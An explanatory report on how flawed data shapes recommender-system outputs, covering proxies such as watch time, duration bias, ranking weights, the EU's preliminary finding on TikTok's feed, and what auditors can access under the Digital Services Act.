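# Bias in, bias out in recommender systems: how flawed data shapes recommendations and how an audit can trace it

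## How recommenders learn from data, and what "bias in, bias out" means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular user. Shopping sites, social networks and streaming services use these systems to suggest videos, posts, songs, products, job advertisements or other people. Engineers fit a statistical model to records of what earlier users saw and did, rather than writing the matching rules by hand, and the model's predictions determine what later users see. "Bias in, bias out" is the usual shorthand for the worry that a fault in the records will reappear in the recommendations. Whether it does, and in what form, depends on how the records come about and how the model uses them.

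### The path of a click

Suppose someone opens a video app. The software picks out perhaps 500 candidate videos from the millions it holds. For each candidate it assembles *features*, which are facts such as the user's past likes, the time of day and the length of the video. A model uses these features to estimate the probability that the user will tap the video, and the software sorts the candidates by that estimate. It may then rearrange the list for reasons such as diversity, fairness and business purposes (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2023, *Causal Inference for Recommendation*). The software sends ten videos to the phone. Six of them appear on the screen as the user scrolls, and the user taps one.

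Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) describe what happens next at Meta in *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training*. The serving software logs the features when it makes a prediction, and a second log records what the user did. Automated jobs join the two logs so that each table row contains a recommendation's features and its outcome. The outcome is the *label*, which the model learns to predict. Some rows are used immediately to update the models already in use. Others are collected into hourly or daily batches, which engineers use to train new versions.

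The timing of the first log matters because if a job looked up the user's likes a day later, the list might already include the video from last night. The model would then learn to predict taps from their own consequences. Engineers call this data leakage, and *RecD* (2022), another account of Meta's pipeline, gives it as the reason for logging features with every request.

Companies differ in which events they record as rows. *Wide & Deep Learning for Recommender Systems* (2016) describes Google's app store, where each showing of an app to a user made one training example, labeled 1 if the user installed the app and 0 if not. In LinkedIn's feed, according to *LiRank* (2024), the label table holds only posts that users saw, not every post the server sent. By that rule the evening's session yields six rows, one labeled 1 and five labeled 0. The four videos below the point where the user stopped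 scrolling get no label, and neither do the 490 candidates that ranked too low to send. LinkedIn's engineers also trained for a time on only 13% of sessions because the join was slow, and moved to all of them after making it faster. Whether such a sample leaves anyone out depends on how the engineers draw it.

The six rows help train the next model, whose rankings determine what the user sees next week and so limit what the user can tap. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 180 papers, describes this as a feedback loop with three stages: collecting data from users, learning a model from the data, and serving the model's results back to users. *Exposure*, which means showing an item to a user, connects the last stage to the first, because users cannot click an item they were not shown, however much they would have liked it.

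### What the model learns from

Explicit feedback is an opinion that a user gives on purpose. In *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) give the examples of Netflix's star ratings and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on TiVo, a television recorder. Most people rate only a small fraction of the items they could, so engineers also infer interest from implicit feedback, such as purchases, searches, browsing and mouse movements.

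Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. Xu and colleagues write an observed click as a product, Y = O × R, where O is 1 if the item reached the user and R is 1 if the item suits the user, so a click requires both. A zero can mean that the user saw the item and did not care for it, or that the user never saw it. The five zeros from the video session are mostly of the first kind. If an engineer also filled in zeros for the 494 unseen candidates, most of those would be guesses. Chen and colleagues describe this shortcut, treating every item without a recorded interaction as a negative, as common in research.

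Public datasets like Amazon's record which items users interacted with but not which items the site showed them, so researchers who need an exposure log often have to simulate one. *LoopMemGR* (2026) did this by training a recommender on one group of users and using it to generate lists for a different group. It marked a listed item "clicked" if it matched the user's next real interaction and "skipped" otherwise. This is reasonable for testing a new model, but such a log could mislead an auditor because it doesn't record what the shop actually showed users.

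Matrix factorisation, the method that Koren and colleagues explain, is the simplest model that shows how records like these become recommendations. It represents each user and each item by a short list of numbers, an *embedding*, and predicts the user's response by a dot product: multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results. With two numbers per list,

predicted rating = (user's 1st × item's 1st) + (user's 2nd × item's 2nd).

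Their illustration places films on two axes, female-oriented to male-oriented and serious to escapist, and measures each predicted rating relative to the film's average. A fictitious user called Gus should love *Dumb and Dumber*, hate *The Color Purple* and rate *Braveheart* about average. Invented coordinates can reproduce these predictions. Positive numbers stand for "male-oriented" and "escapist", and Gus has the embedding (0.9, 1.0).

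| Film | Embedding | Calculation | Prediction, relative to the film's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dumb and Dumber* | (0.8, 1.2) | 0.72 + 1.20 | +1.92 |
| *Braveheart* | (1.0, −0.9) | 0.90 − 0.90 | 0 |
| *The Color Purple* | (−1.0, −0.9) | −0.90 − 0.90 | −1.80 |

In practice, the program learns the numbers from the known ratings. It starts with arbitrary values and, after each rating, adjusts both embeddings to reduce the error. A small penalty on large numbers keeps the model from fitting every quirk of the data. Suppose Gus accidentally rates *Dumb and Dumber* only 1.0 above its average. The error is 1.0 − 1.92 = −0.92. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring the penalty and the change to Gus's own numbers, the film's embedding moves from (0.8, 1.2) to about (0.72, 1.11). For a second user with the embedding (0.5, 0.5), whose own ratings contain no mistakes, the prediction falls from 1.00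 to 0.91. One mistake hardly matters among millions of ratings, but mistakes in the same direction add up and distort predictions even for people who didn't make them.

The embeddings can also pick up social patterns that nobody entered as data. When Koren and colleagues factorised Netflix's table of users and films using only the ratings, the first dimension had lowbrow comedies and horror films for a male or adolescent audience at one end, and serious dramas and comedies with strong female leads at the other.

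Current systems are much larger and compute their predictions differently. Zhao and colleagues put the size of modern recommendation models at over 12 trillion parameters. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequential model, which uses the order of a person's past actions to predict the next one. X ranks its For You feed with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) traces the design to the language model Grok-1. Generative recommenders choose an item by generating its identifying code piece by piece, whereas older models score each item separately. All of these systems still learn from records of past behaviour, so a bad record can still affect what they recommend to users who had no part in creating it.

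### Faults in training data and faults in input data

Training data determines the numbers inside the model. Input data is what the system looks up when it makes a recommendation: the user's profile, the context and the item's metadata. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) lists properties of the request, the item, the user and the interface among the inputs. A fault in either kind of data can spoil a recommendation, but the harm spreads differently.

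If a logging error on one brand of phone loses half of all taps, the training table records real interest as 0, and the model learns to underestimate the appeal of whatever those phones' owners enjoy. Anybody with similar tastes then gets worse recommendations, on any phone. If someone tags a Portuguese film as Spanish, a sound model applies a good rule to a wrong fact, and the damage is limited to that film and the people who miss it or get it by mistake. Koren and colleagues mention a subtler case, in which the person using a household's account changes over time. A parent who opens the app after a child has used it may get cartoons.

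An auditor who can edit the data can quickly tell input errors from training-data errors. Correcting an input changes the next recommendation, whereas correcting training rows changes nothing until engineers retrain the model. But input errors can also become training-data errors, because pipelines like Meta's log the features at serving time. If a film is wrongly tagged as Spanish, that tag goes into a training row together with the viewer's reaction. Spanish speakers skip the film, and the next model learns that they like films in Spanish slightly less.

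### What counts as bias

Chen and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed used the word "bias" vaguely and inconsistently, with "selection bias", for example, meaning different things in different papers. They define *data bias* as a mismatch between the distribution the training data came from and the ideal distribution on which the model should do well. A distribution here means how often each combination of user, item and response occurs.

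A small example shows how the mismatch adds error. A film service has 1,000 possible user-film pairs. Users have rated 100 of them, all films they chose to watch, and gave 4 stars on average. They would have given the other 900 an average of 2.5, so the average over all pairs is 2.65. The simplest model predicts the same rating for every pair. If it is judged by average squared error, the best prediction is 4 for the recorded pairs but 2.65 for all pairs. Using 4 instead of 2.65 for every pair adds (4 − 2.65)², or about 1.8, to the average squared error. With ten times as many users with the same habits, the service would have 1,000 ratings out of 10,000 possible pairs, and the excess error would be just as large. Chen and colleagues make the general point that even with a very large training set, the model that best fits the recorded data can be worse than the model that would serve users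 best.

In this definition, "ideal" depends on the system's purpose. Researchers often choose to count every user-item pair equally. If the service only needs to predict how people will rate films they pick for themselves, the 100 ratings are the right sample and there is no bias. The definition also covers only training data. The wider term *data defect* covers any way in which the training or input data differs from what the system's goal requires, including the mistagged film.

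Two technical uses of "bias" don't imply a fault. In matrix factorisation, a bias is a correction for a user who tends to rate above or below the average, or a film that tends to be rated above or below it. If the average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above it and Joe rates 0.3 below it, the starting estimate of Joe's rating for *Titanic* is 3.9. An *inductive bias* is an assumption that engineers build into a model so that it can generalise at all, such as the assumption that a dot product captures taste.

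Data can be unsuited to a goal even when every row is correct. In *Recommender Systems Under European AI Regulations*, Di Noia and colleagues (2022) distinguish *statistical bias*, the discrepancy between how the world is and how the system encodes it, from *societal bias*, the divergence between how the world should be and how it is. In *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) divide statistical bias into problems of sampling and measurement. Sampling is a problem for a bank because it learns about repayment only from people it lent to. Measurement is a problem when credit records count only formal loans, which understates how reliably members of some immigrant communities have repaid informal ones. They illustrate societal bias with a hypothetical in which crime is measured perfectly. The data would have no statistical bias, but crime rates would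 still reflect an unequal society, including in how the law defines a crime.

The same log can be consistent with either statistical or societal bias. Suppose a job site's records show women applying for engineering posts less often than men. If the site seldom showed women those posts, the log understates their interest and the bias is statistical. If the site showed the posts equally to men and women, but women stayed away because of how engineering firms treat them, the log is accurate and the bias is societal. A model that fits that log perfectly will still steer women away from engineering. Better data can fix the statistical bias, but addressing the societal bias requires a decision about what the site is for, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that some societal bias may have no technical solution. The two kinds also overlap. For example, they note that when arrest records are used to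 measure crime, racist policing makes the measurement inaccurate.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) uses "bias" more narrowly, for learned patterns that do not accurately reflect the real world, and treats how a system should behave as a question of fairness. By that definition, the second job site has a fairness problem but no bias. A finding of "no bias in the data" in an audit may therefore mean only that the record is accurate.

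### From "garbage in" to "bias in"

The idea that flawed input produces flawed output is older than electronic computers. In 1864 Charles Babbage, who designed the first programmable computing machine, recalled people asking him whether the machine would still give right answers if it were given wrong figures. Programmers were using the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" by the late 1950s. People usually credit George Fuechsel of IBM with the phrase, and a 1957 newspaper article introduced it to a wider public.

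The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), adapted the idiom "garbage in, garbage out" to software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. She credits the title to Maron Deering, who suggested it in 2016. The original idiom is about wrong data, which can be cleaned. Mayson makes the stronger claim that even accurate data can lead to unequal predictions, because "all prediction functions like a mirror". If an event happened more often to black people than to white people in the past data, an accurate model will predict it more often for black people in future. Like Di Noia and colleagues, she insists on finding out whether a disparity comes from distorted data or from a real difference between groups. Marijuana arrest data is distorted because black and white Americans use the drug at about equal rates, but police arrest black users far more often.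 If the event itself differs between groups because of social and economic divides, no adjustment of the data or the algorithm will remove the disparity without making the prediction less accurate.

The mirror comparison only partly fits a recommender, because its output helps produce the next round of data. Even for a single round of training, "bias in, bias out" can mean at least three things, which a numerical example can distinguish. Suppose listeners on a music service would give women artists 40% of their plays if they came across all artists equally, but the logged share is 30%.

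- *Inherited*: women get 30% of the recommendations. The model has copied the skew.
- *Amplified*: women get less than 30%, say 20%. Chen and colleagues report the analogous effect for popular items, which some algorithms recommend even more often than their popularity warrants.
- *Reversed*: women get more than 40%. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, call this bias reversal and prove that some kinds of discriminatory selection into the data can cause it.

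A result between 30% and 40% would mean the model had undone part of the skew. Repeated retraining can also turn a small amplification into a large one. If each round cut the odds of a woman's track appearing by a tenth, and plays followed the recommendations exactly, the women's share would fall from 30% to 13% in ten rounds. Real listeners also search and choose for themselves, so researchers study the loop by simulation. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a recommender produces lists, simulated users respond, and the researchers retrain the model on the responses before the next cycle.

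Which reading fits a given system is an empirical question, and the later sections test all three. Comparing the log with the recommendations is enough to distinguish 30% from 20%. Recognising a reversal, or deciding whether 30% is a fault at all, also requires the 40% figure. That figure is not in the log and matters only if the service aims for equal exposure.

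## Stating the goal and checking the signal that stands in for it

An auditor who opens the data before writing down the system's goal has nothing to compare the data with. For example, the number of seconds people spent on each video is useful to a company that wants to sell more advertising time, but it may mislead a company that wants viewers to be glad they watched.

A usable goal names the product, the people it should serve and the unit of success. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), a policy brief on auditing large platforms under European law, points out that YouTube recommends videos on its homepage, in search, through autoplay, beside the current video and in its Shorts section. Each of these has its own development team and objectives, so the goal "YouTube should recommend good videos" gives an auditor little to test. An auditor could, at least in principle,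 test "The homepage should show adults videos that they are glad, the next day, to have watched" by asking those viewers.

It also matters whose goal it is. If a company wants to maximise watch time, then watch time is the goal itself, not a proxy. A critic who finds the feed depressing disagrees with that goal, and cleaner data won't settle the disagreement.

### From goal to score

No service can ask people the next day about every video, so engineers substitute something measurable for the goal. Ziv Epstein, first author of a study of social media feeds, told Stanford (2026) that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure. Engineers then turn the measurement into a label and combine predictions of several labels into a score that orders the feed.

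| Step | Example | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Videos the viewer is glad to have seen | The goal is missing, vague, or silent about people the system affects |
| Proxy | Watch time | People also watch for reasons other than enjoyment |
| Label | 1 for at least 60 seconds of watching, otherwise 0 | The cut-off discards information, and a clip under a minute can never earn a 1 |
| Score | A weighted sum of the predicted chances of watching, liking and replying | The weights favour the wrong behaviour |

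Real scores can draw on many labels. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's ranking in April 2023 as based on predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone had to choose two minutes as the threshold for counting lingering as a sign of interest.

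All four steps can fail even when the log is accurate, so an auditor should go through them before looking for missing rows or broken timestamps.

### How watch time favours long videos

Suppose a service has to rank a 30-second recipe video and a 10-minute gossip video whose title promises a revelation. Nine in ten viewers watch the recipe to the end and the rest leave after 5 seconds, so its average watch time is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 27.5 seconds. Half the gossip video's viewers leave after 20 seconds and the other half wait 3 minutes for the revelation before giving up, so its average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 180 = 100 seconds. When asked the next day, 80% of the recipe's viewers are glad to have seen it, compared with 30% of the gossip video's viewers.

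| Ranking signal | Recipe | Gossip | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average watch time | 27.5 seconds | 100 seconds | Gossip |
| Watched at least 60 seconds | 0% | 50% | Gossip |
| Watched at least 90% of the video | 90% | 0% | Recipe |
| Glad to have seen it | 80% | 30% | Recipe |

In ten minutes, a person could see about 22 clips like the recipe and be glad of 17, or six videos like the gossip and be glad of about two. Counting minutes instead of videos narrows the gap. If the glad viewers are all among those who stayed longest, the person would be glad of about 9 of the ten minutes with the recipes and about 5 with the gossip. A goal stated only in terms of "videos" doesn't specify which count matters.

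The label based on watching 90% of the video happens to give the right order here, but it has the opposite weakness of favoring short videos. A student who leaves a ten-minute lecture after eight useful minutes counts as a 0, while someone who lets a six-second clip run out counts as a 1.

Watch time depends on a video's length as well as on the viewer's interest, a problem researchers call *duration bias*. *DVR* (2022) compared the watch times that several leading recommenders predicted for short videos of different lengths. It found that the models tended to amplify the duration bias in their training data and recommended too many of the longer videos. The comparison also included LongRec, a deliberately trivial program that ranks videos by length alone. An auditor can use the same baseline, because if a personalised model hardly beats LongRec on a company's chosen measure, that measure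 is a poor test of whether the model has learned users' tastes.

Zhan (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, proposes a correction called D2Q. It treats video length as a *confounder*, a factor that influences two things and so distorts the apparent relation between them. Length affects both which videos the service shows and how long people can watch them. The first effect arises because a system optimized for watch time shows long videos more often. D2Q is meant to remove this effect and keep the second, which is a natural property of the video.

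The method groups logged views of videos with similar lengths. Within each group, it replaces each watch time with a *quantile*, the share of the group's views that were shorter. A model learns to predict this quantile, and the software then looks up the corresponding watch time in the group. If the recipe's 27.5 seconds exceeds 70% of the views of half-minute clips, while the gossip's 100 seconds exceeds only 40% of the views of ten-minute videos, the model should predict about 0.7 for the recipe and 0.4 for the gossip. These values reflect the videos' appeal much better than the raw seconds do.

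The last step, however, turns 0.7 back into 27.5 seconds and 0.4 back into 100 seconds. If the service ranks by these times, the gossip still comes first. D2Q works as intended here, because its purpose is to predict watch time accurately, and Zhan reports that it substantially increased video consumption on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. A service that wants viewers to be glad could rank by the quantile instead, but the quantile would be a new proxy and would need its own check.

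*Counteracting Duration Bias in Video Recommendation via Counterfactual Watch Time* (2024) raises the further objection that corrections that group videos by length and normalise watch time treat every complete play as equally strong interest. In real datasets, complete plays differed in how often explicit feedback accompanied them. One person who finishes the 30-second recipe video might have left a second later, and another would have watched for three more minutes, but the log records 30 seconds for both. The paper proposes estimating how long each viewer would have watched had the video been long enough. This improved recommendations in tests on three datasets and with live users.

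Nobody can observe that hypothetical time, so the estimate depends on a theory of why people stop watching. The model equates the hypothetical time with the time at which the viewer benefits most. That is plausible for recipes, but much less so for the gossip, where half the viewers stayed for a revelation that never came, or for anyone who keeps watching something upsetting.

### What the weights reward

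Facebook's emoji reactions show how the last step, the score, can fail. Before 2016, as Meßmer and Degeling recount, Facebook's like button gave the ranking software a 1 or 0. In 2016 Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face. Reactions seemed to indicate attention better than likes did, and Facebook began to count each emoji five times as much as a like.

If likes and emojis were the only signals, with a like worth one point and an emoji worth five, a post with 100 likes would score 100 and a post with 25 angry faces would score 125. The second post would rank higher with a quarter of the responses. The new buttons let people distinguish anger from affection, but the ranking ignored that distinction because every emoji had the same weight.

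Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook eventually reversed it, and users then received less problematic content. This improvement is better evidence of the change's effect than the criticism alone, but it is only a before-and-after comparison, and the emoji weight was one variable among many. Meßmer and Degeling write only that the change "seemed" to have an enormous impact.

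The fault at Facebook was in a weight that engineers chose by hand, so an audit of the training data would not have found it. The angry clicks in the data were real, and more accurate logging would not have fixed the problem. Outsiders often can't see such weights. X, for example, left them out of the ranking code it published.

### What people engage with and what they say they want

Researchers can ask users whether a strong reaction means approval. Milli and colleagues did so in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States, having registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and covered the page so they couldn't read it yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. They then showed participants both sets in random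 order and asked, for each tweet, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

The second set helps test another possible explanation, that someone's feed contains angry posts because the person follows angry people. Both sets reflect the same choices about whom to follow, so a difference between them probably comes from the ranking.

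Overall, participants wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary, and by a common rule of thumb even 0.2 is a small difference. For political tweets, participants wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18. Ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 overall and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also made readers angrier (0.27) and a little happier (0.12). Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spend more time on the site with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one.

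Ranking by the proxy therefore served the goal slightly better than no ranking for the average tweet, but worse for political tweets. An audit that reported only the average would have missed the political result.

The researchers also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers and kept the top ten. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side. If the goal includes exposure to opposing views, what people say they want is also an imperfect proxy. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side, although it also had only about twenty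 tweets to choose from.

The sample limits how far these results generalize. Participants were younger than Twitter's American users and more likely to be Democrats (56%, against 43% in a 2020 national survey). They may also have grown tired while answering questions about twenty tweets in a row. The study also covers a single moment. Over the years, the ranking influences whom people follow and what authors write, so it affects the chronological timeline too, and its true effect could be larger than the study measured.

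### When watching counts as wanting

A prominent recent dispute over a proxy concerns TikTok's For You feed. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that the feed breaches the Digital Services Act, a European law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, describes a "rabbit hole effect" in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

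If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's recommender system takes this as "positive signs of interest", according to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). The person may be interested, but may also be worried, ill or unable to look away, and the log records the same viewing time in each case. TikTok offers a "not interested" button, but the Commission found that the feed gives viewing time priority over this choice, as The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026) reports. That would be a weighting failure as well as a doubtful proxy, since TikTok collects the better signal but gives more weight to the weaker one.

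*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials told reporters they had obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and system designers. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of similar ones. Labels that describe one view at a time, even survey answers collected after every video, could miss this harm, because viewers might truthfully say they were glad of each video and still be worse off after three hundred. The goal would have to cover the sequence as well as the single item.

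In a statement carried by AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), TikTok called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and said they distort its platform's architecture. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission can impose a fine, of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, only if it confirms its view. Because officials are keeping their specific test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them, outsiders can't yet check the central claim about viewing time. An auditor should cite that claim as an allegation by a regulator with good access to evidence, not as an established fact about TikTok's code.

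TikTok's published risk report contains another proxy problem. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the company acknowledges the risk of repeated exposure and uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos. The report rates the remaining risk as "Medium", based partly on how many rule-breaking videos TikTok removed. But dispersion deals with videos that the rules allow, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether it works. The report also measures TikTok's user tools by how many people adopt them, when it should measure whether they change the feed.

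### What behaviour can and cannot tell an auditor

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences and to disable viewing time as a signal. The drawback is that platforms rarely observe what users say they want, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, whereas every view produces a watch time. People also describe themselves flatteringly. Someone may ask for documentaries but watch football every night, and that viewing is real evidence of taste. The software does not cause every unpleasant feed, either. Milli and colleagues point to studies in which YouTube users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

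Collecting more watch times reduces random error, but it doesn't show whether the label means what engineers think it means. A small survey of viewers can help check this. Suppose an auditor asks viewers about 1,000 views that earned the label 1, and they were glad of 750. The label was right 75% of the time overall. But if 100 of those views were of weight-loss videos and viewers were glad of only 30, the label was right 30% of the time for weight loss and 80% of the time for the other 900 views. With 100 answers, the margin of error for weight loss is about 9 percentage points either way, much smaller than the 50-point gap. Because the troubling topics are often rare, the auditor should deliberately survey more views of them than a random sample would contain.

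Watch time is reliable evidence of what people did, but weak evidence of why they did it. Behaviour is hard to fake in the sense that viewers can't easily use watch time to make themselves look better. But other people can manipulate it, as the maker of the gossip video did by promising a revelation.

A service doesn't have to choose between passive engagement and stated preferences. Milli and colleagues mention one method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and predicts stated preferences, and another based on when users come back. An auditor can reasonably conclude that a behavioural label needs validation for each kind of content that matters to the goal. A company that has never done this has no basis for saying that its label measures satisfaction.

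### Turning a vague harm into a test

No measurement could refute the accusation "The feed harms young people's mental health" as it stands. Meßmer and Degeling propose a four-step audit to address this. The auditors first study the platform and decide whom to involve, such as developers, lawyers and people affected. They then write scenarios, choose measurements, and evaluate the results in a report that others can reproduce. A scenario has four parts, shown here with Meßmer and Degeling's example and a version for the weight-loss case.

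| Part | Meßmer and Degeling's example | Weight-loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Affected party | A young adult in a personal crisis | A new user aged 19 who watches ten weight-loss videos to the end |
| Harm | Excessive exposure to content about self-harm | Over a quarter of the next 200 videos are about weight loss, although the user presses "not interested" on each one |
| Platform element | The recommender behind a social media timeline | The main feed, including its use of viewing time and of the button |
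| Further impact | More mental health crises among young adults | Worse body image, or relapse into an eating disorder |

The second version is useful because it can fail a test. An auditor could set up 40 pairs of test accounts that behave identically, except that one account in each pair presses the button. If weight-loss videos made up 33% of the feed without the button and 30% with it, the button would be nearly useless. If the button cut the share to 5%, the scenario would be wrong and the auditor should say so. The 40 pairs count as 40 observations, not thousands, because each video in a feed depends on what the account did before.

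The threshold of a quarter needs a reason, preferably from a psychologist, and the auditor should fix it before seeing the results. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to pick whichever number supports the desired conclusion. One abstract risk also leads to many scenarios, and a company that chooses among them itself could pick those it expects to pass, a form of what Meßmer and Degeling call "audit-washing".

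Test accounts can establish the third part of the scenario but not the fourth, because automated accounts can't experience harm to body image. Meßmer and Degeling therefore call for sociological and psychological research alongside the technical measurements. Reproducibility is harder to arrange, because publishing a test so that others can repeat the audit after the platform changes also lets the platform recognise the test accounts. The Commission gave this risk as its reason for secrecy.

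For an audit of data, the scenario also needs to name the step in the chain that the auditor suspects. If a button is useless, its presses may never reach the training table, they may arrive but be left out of the label, or the score may give them too little weight. All three faults would look the same from a test account, so the auditor needs the event log, the rule that turns events into labels, and the weights to tell them apart.

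## What an auditor can obtain, and under which rules

What an auditor can learn about a recommender's data depends on who the auditor is. Anyone can open a test account and note what appears. A company's own engineers can change the training data and retrain the model. Outside researchers in Europe have gained legal rights to more access than the public has but less than the engineers have. By mid-September 2026, however, regulators had approved no requests under the most important of these rights.

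### Five levels of access

In the earlier job site example, the log shows women applying for engineering posts less often than men. An auditor wants to know whether the site rarely showed women those posts, and whether the log is why women get fewer engineering recommendations today.

| Access | What the auditor can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether test accounts that differ only in stated sex receive different posts | Whether the data, the model or a hand-written rule causes the difference |
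| Donated user data | What some real women and men saw and clicked | Whether people who didn't volunteer had the same experience |
| Platform data | Whether the site showed engineering posts equally to all its users | How engineers turned the log into labels and features |
| Code | Which events count as a label, and which features the model receives | What the model learned, and which settings the live system uses |
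| Model and training data | Whether changing the suspect rows and retraining changes the recommendations | How women would have responded to posts the site never showed them |

Researchers who can see only outputs often use *sock puppets*, accounts that imitate users under controlled conditions. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used twin profiles to test what influences TikTok's feed. Following an account had the strongest effect. Such a test doesn't identify which part of the system produced the effect. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who audited the code that X published, point out that a skewed feed could come from the choice of candidate posts, the ranking weights, paid verification or specially selected content. Faulty training data could also be the cause. Sock puppets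 also imitate people imperfectly, and platforms' terms of service often restrict them.

Real users can donate their data to an auditor. They can install a browser extension that records what they see, or request their personal data from the platform under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and pass it on. But these volunteers may not resemble other users. Suppose a quarter of a service's users are heavy users, whose feeds are 20% politics, while everyone else's feeds are 8% politics. The average user's feed is then 11% politics. If three quarters of the donors are heavy users, the average donor's feed is 17% politics. The auditor can correct this by reweighting the donors, but only after learning what share of all users are heavy users, and the platform may be the only source for that figure.

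Platform data can cover every user. Researchers have usually obtained it through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Panigutti and colleagues warn that the platform controls what the API returns, and that the data may leave out what users experienced or give only totals. Totals can be useless for a data audit. If the job site reports only that a vacancy had 10,000 views, the auditor doesn't know how many of the viewers were women.

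### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, X, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn among the companies covered, and notes that the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Most of these rules don't apply to a small job board.

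Six articles matter most to someone auditing a recommender. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language. Under Article 38, very large platforms must also offer at least one version that does not use *profiling*, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, minors and health (Article 34), reduce those risks (Article 35), and undergo a yearly independent audit (Article 37). Article 40 gives regulators and researchers access to data.

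An auditor learns less about data from Article 27 than its wording suggests. A platform could name watch time as a main parameter without mentioning that it counts only views of at least 60 seconds. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) found that TikTok defined main parameters as "broad categories of signals" and Snap as the primary factors that determine the output, while Google and X did not define them at all. Article 38 lets an auditor compare the same person's feed with profiling on and off. A difference suggests that personal data affects the recommendations, though the two versions may also differ in other ways.

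Article 37 auditors formally have the best access of any outsiders. Panigutti and colleagues explain that platforms must open their algorithmic systems to them, including testing environments. Auditors used this access unevenly in the first round. According to Chapman, the auditor of Google and YouTube checked whether recommendations changed when a user changed the settings. Pinterest's auditor read model documentation and code. Facebook's auditor seems to have worked mainly from documents, and X's auditor never carried out its planned "substantive testing" because it lacked the resources. Chapman was struck by how little the audits discussed actual platform data.

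The auditors also borrowed definitions from the companies they were auditing. Facebook's auditor, Ernst & Young, noted that many obligations had to be supplemented by the company's own interpretation of ambiguous terms. Someone had to define the terms, but a company that defines "easily accessible" for its own audit has an interest in a lenient definition. Meßmer and Degeling's warning about *audit-washing* again applies, since an audit can make a platform appear accountable without seriously testing it. They expected the lack of concrete methods to encourage this, and the first round of audits gave their view some support. Not all auditors are pliant, however. In 2026 FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*), although a missing age check is much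 easier to notice than a skewed log.

Scott and Jahangir looked for patterns in the 2026 risk and audit reports, some of which platforms had yet to publish. They traced four topics through the filings of 12 services: the Commission's guidelines on minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. The quality of recommendation data was not among the four, though the reports may still cover it. An auditor may not be able to use even the numbers the reports give. TikTok said it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. It was unclear whether that was all the AI-generated content on the platform, so an auditor could not calculate what share TikTok caught. The share would be 88% if TikTok missed 10 million such videos, and half if it missed 75.7 million.

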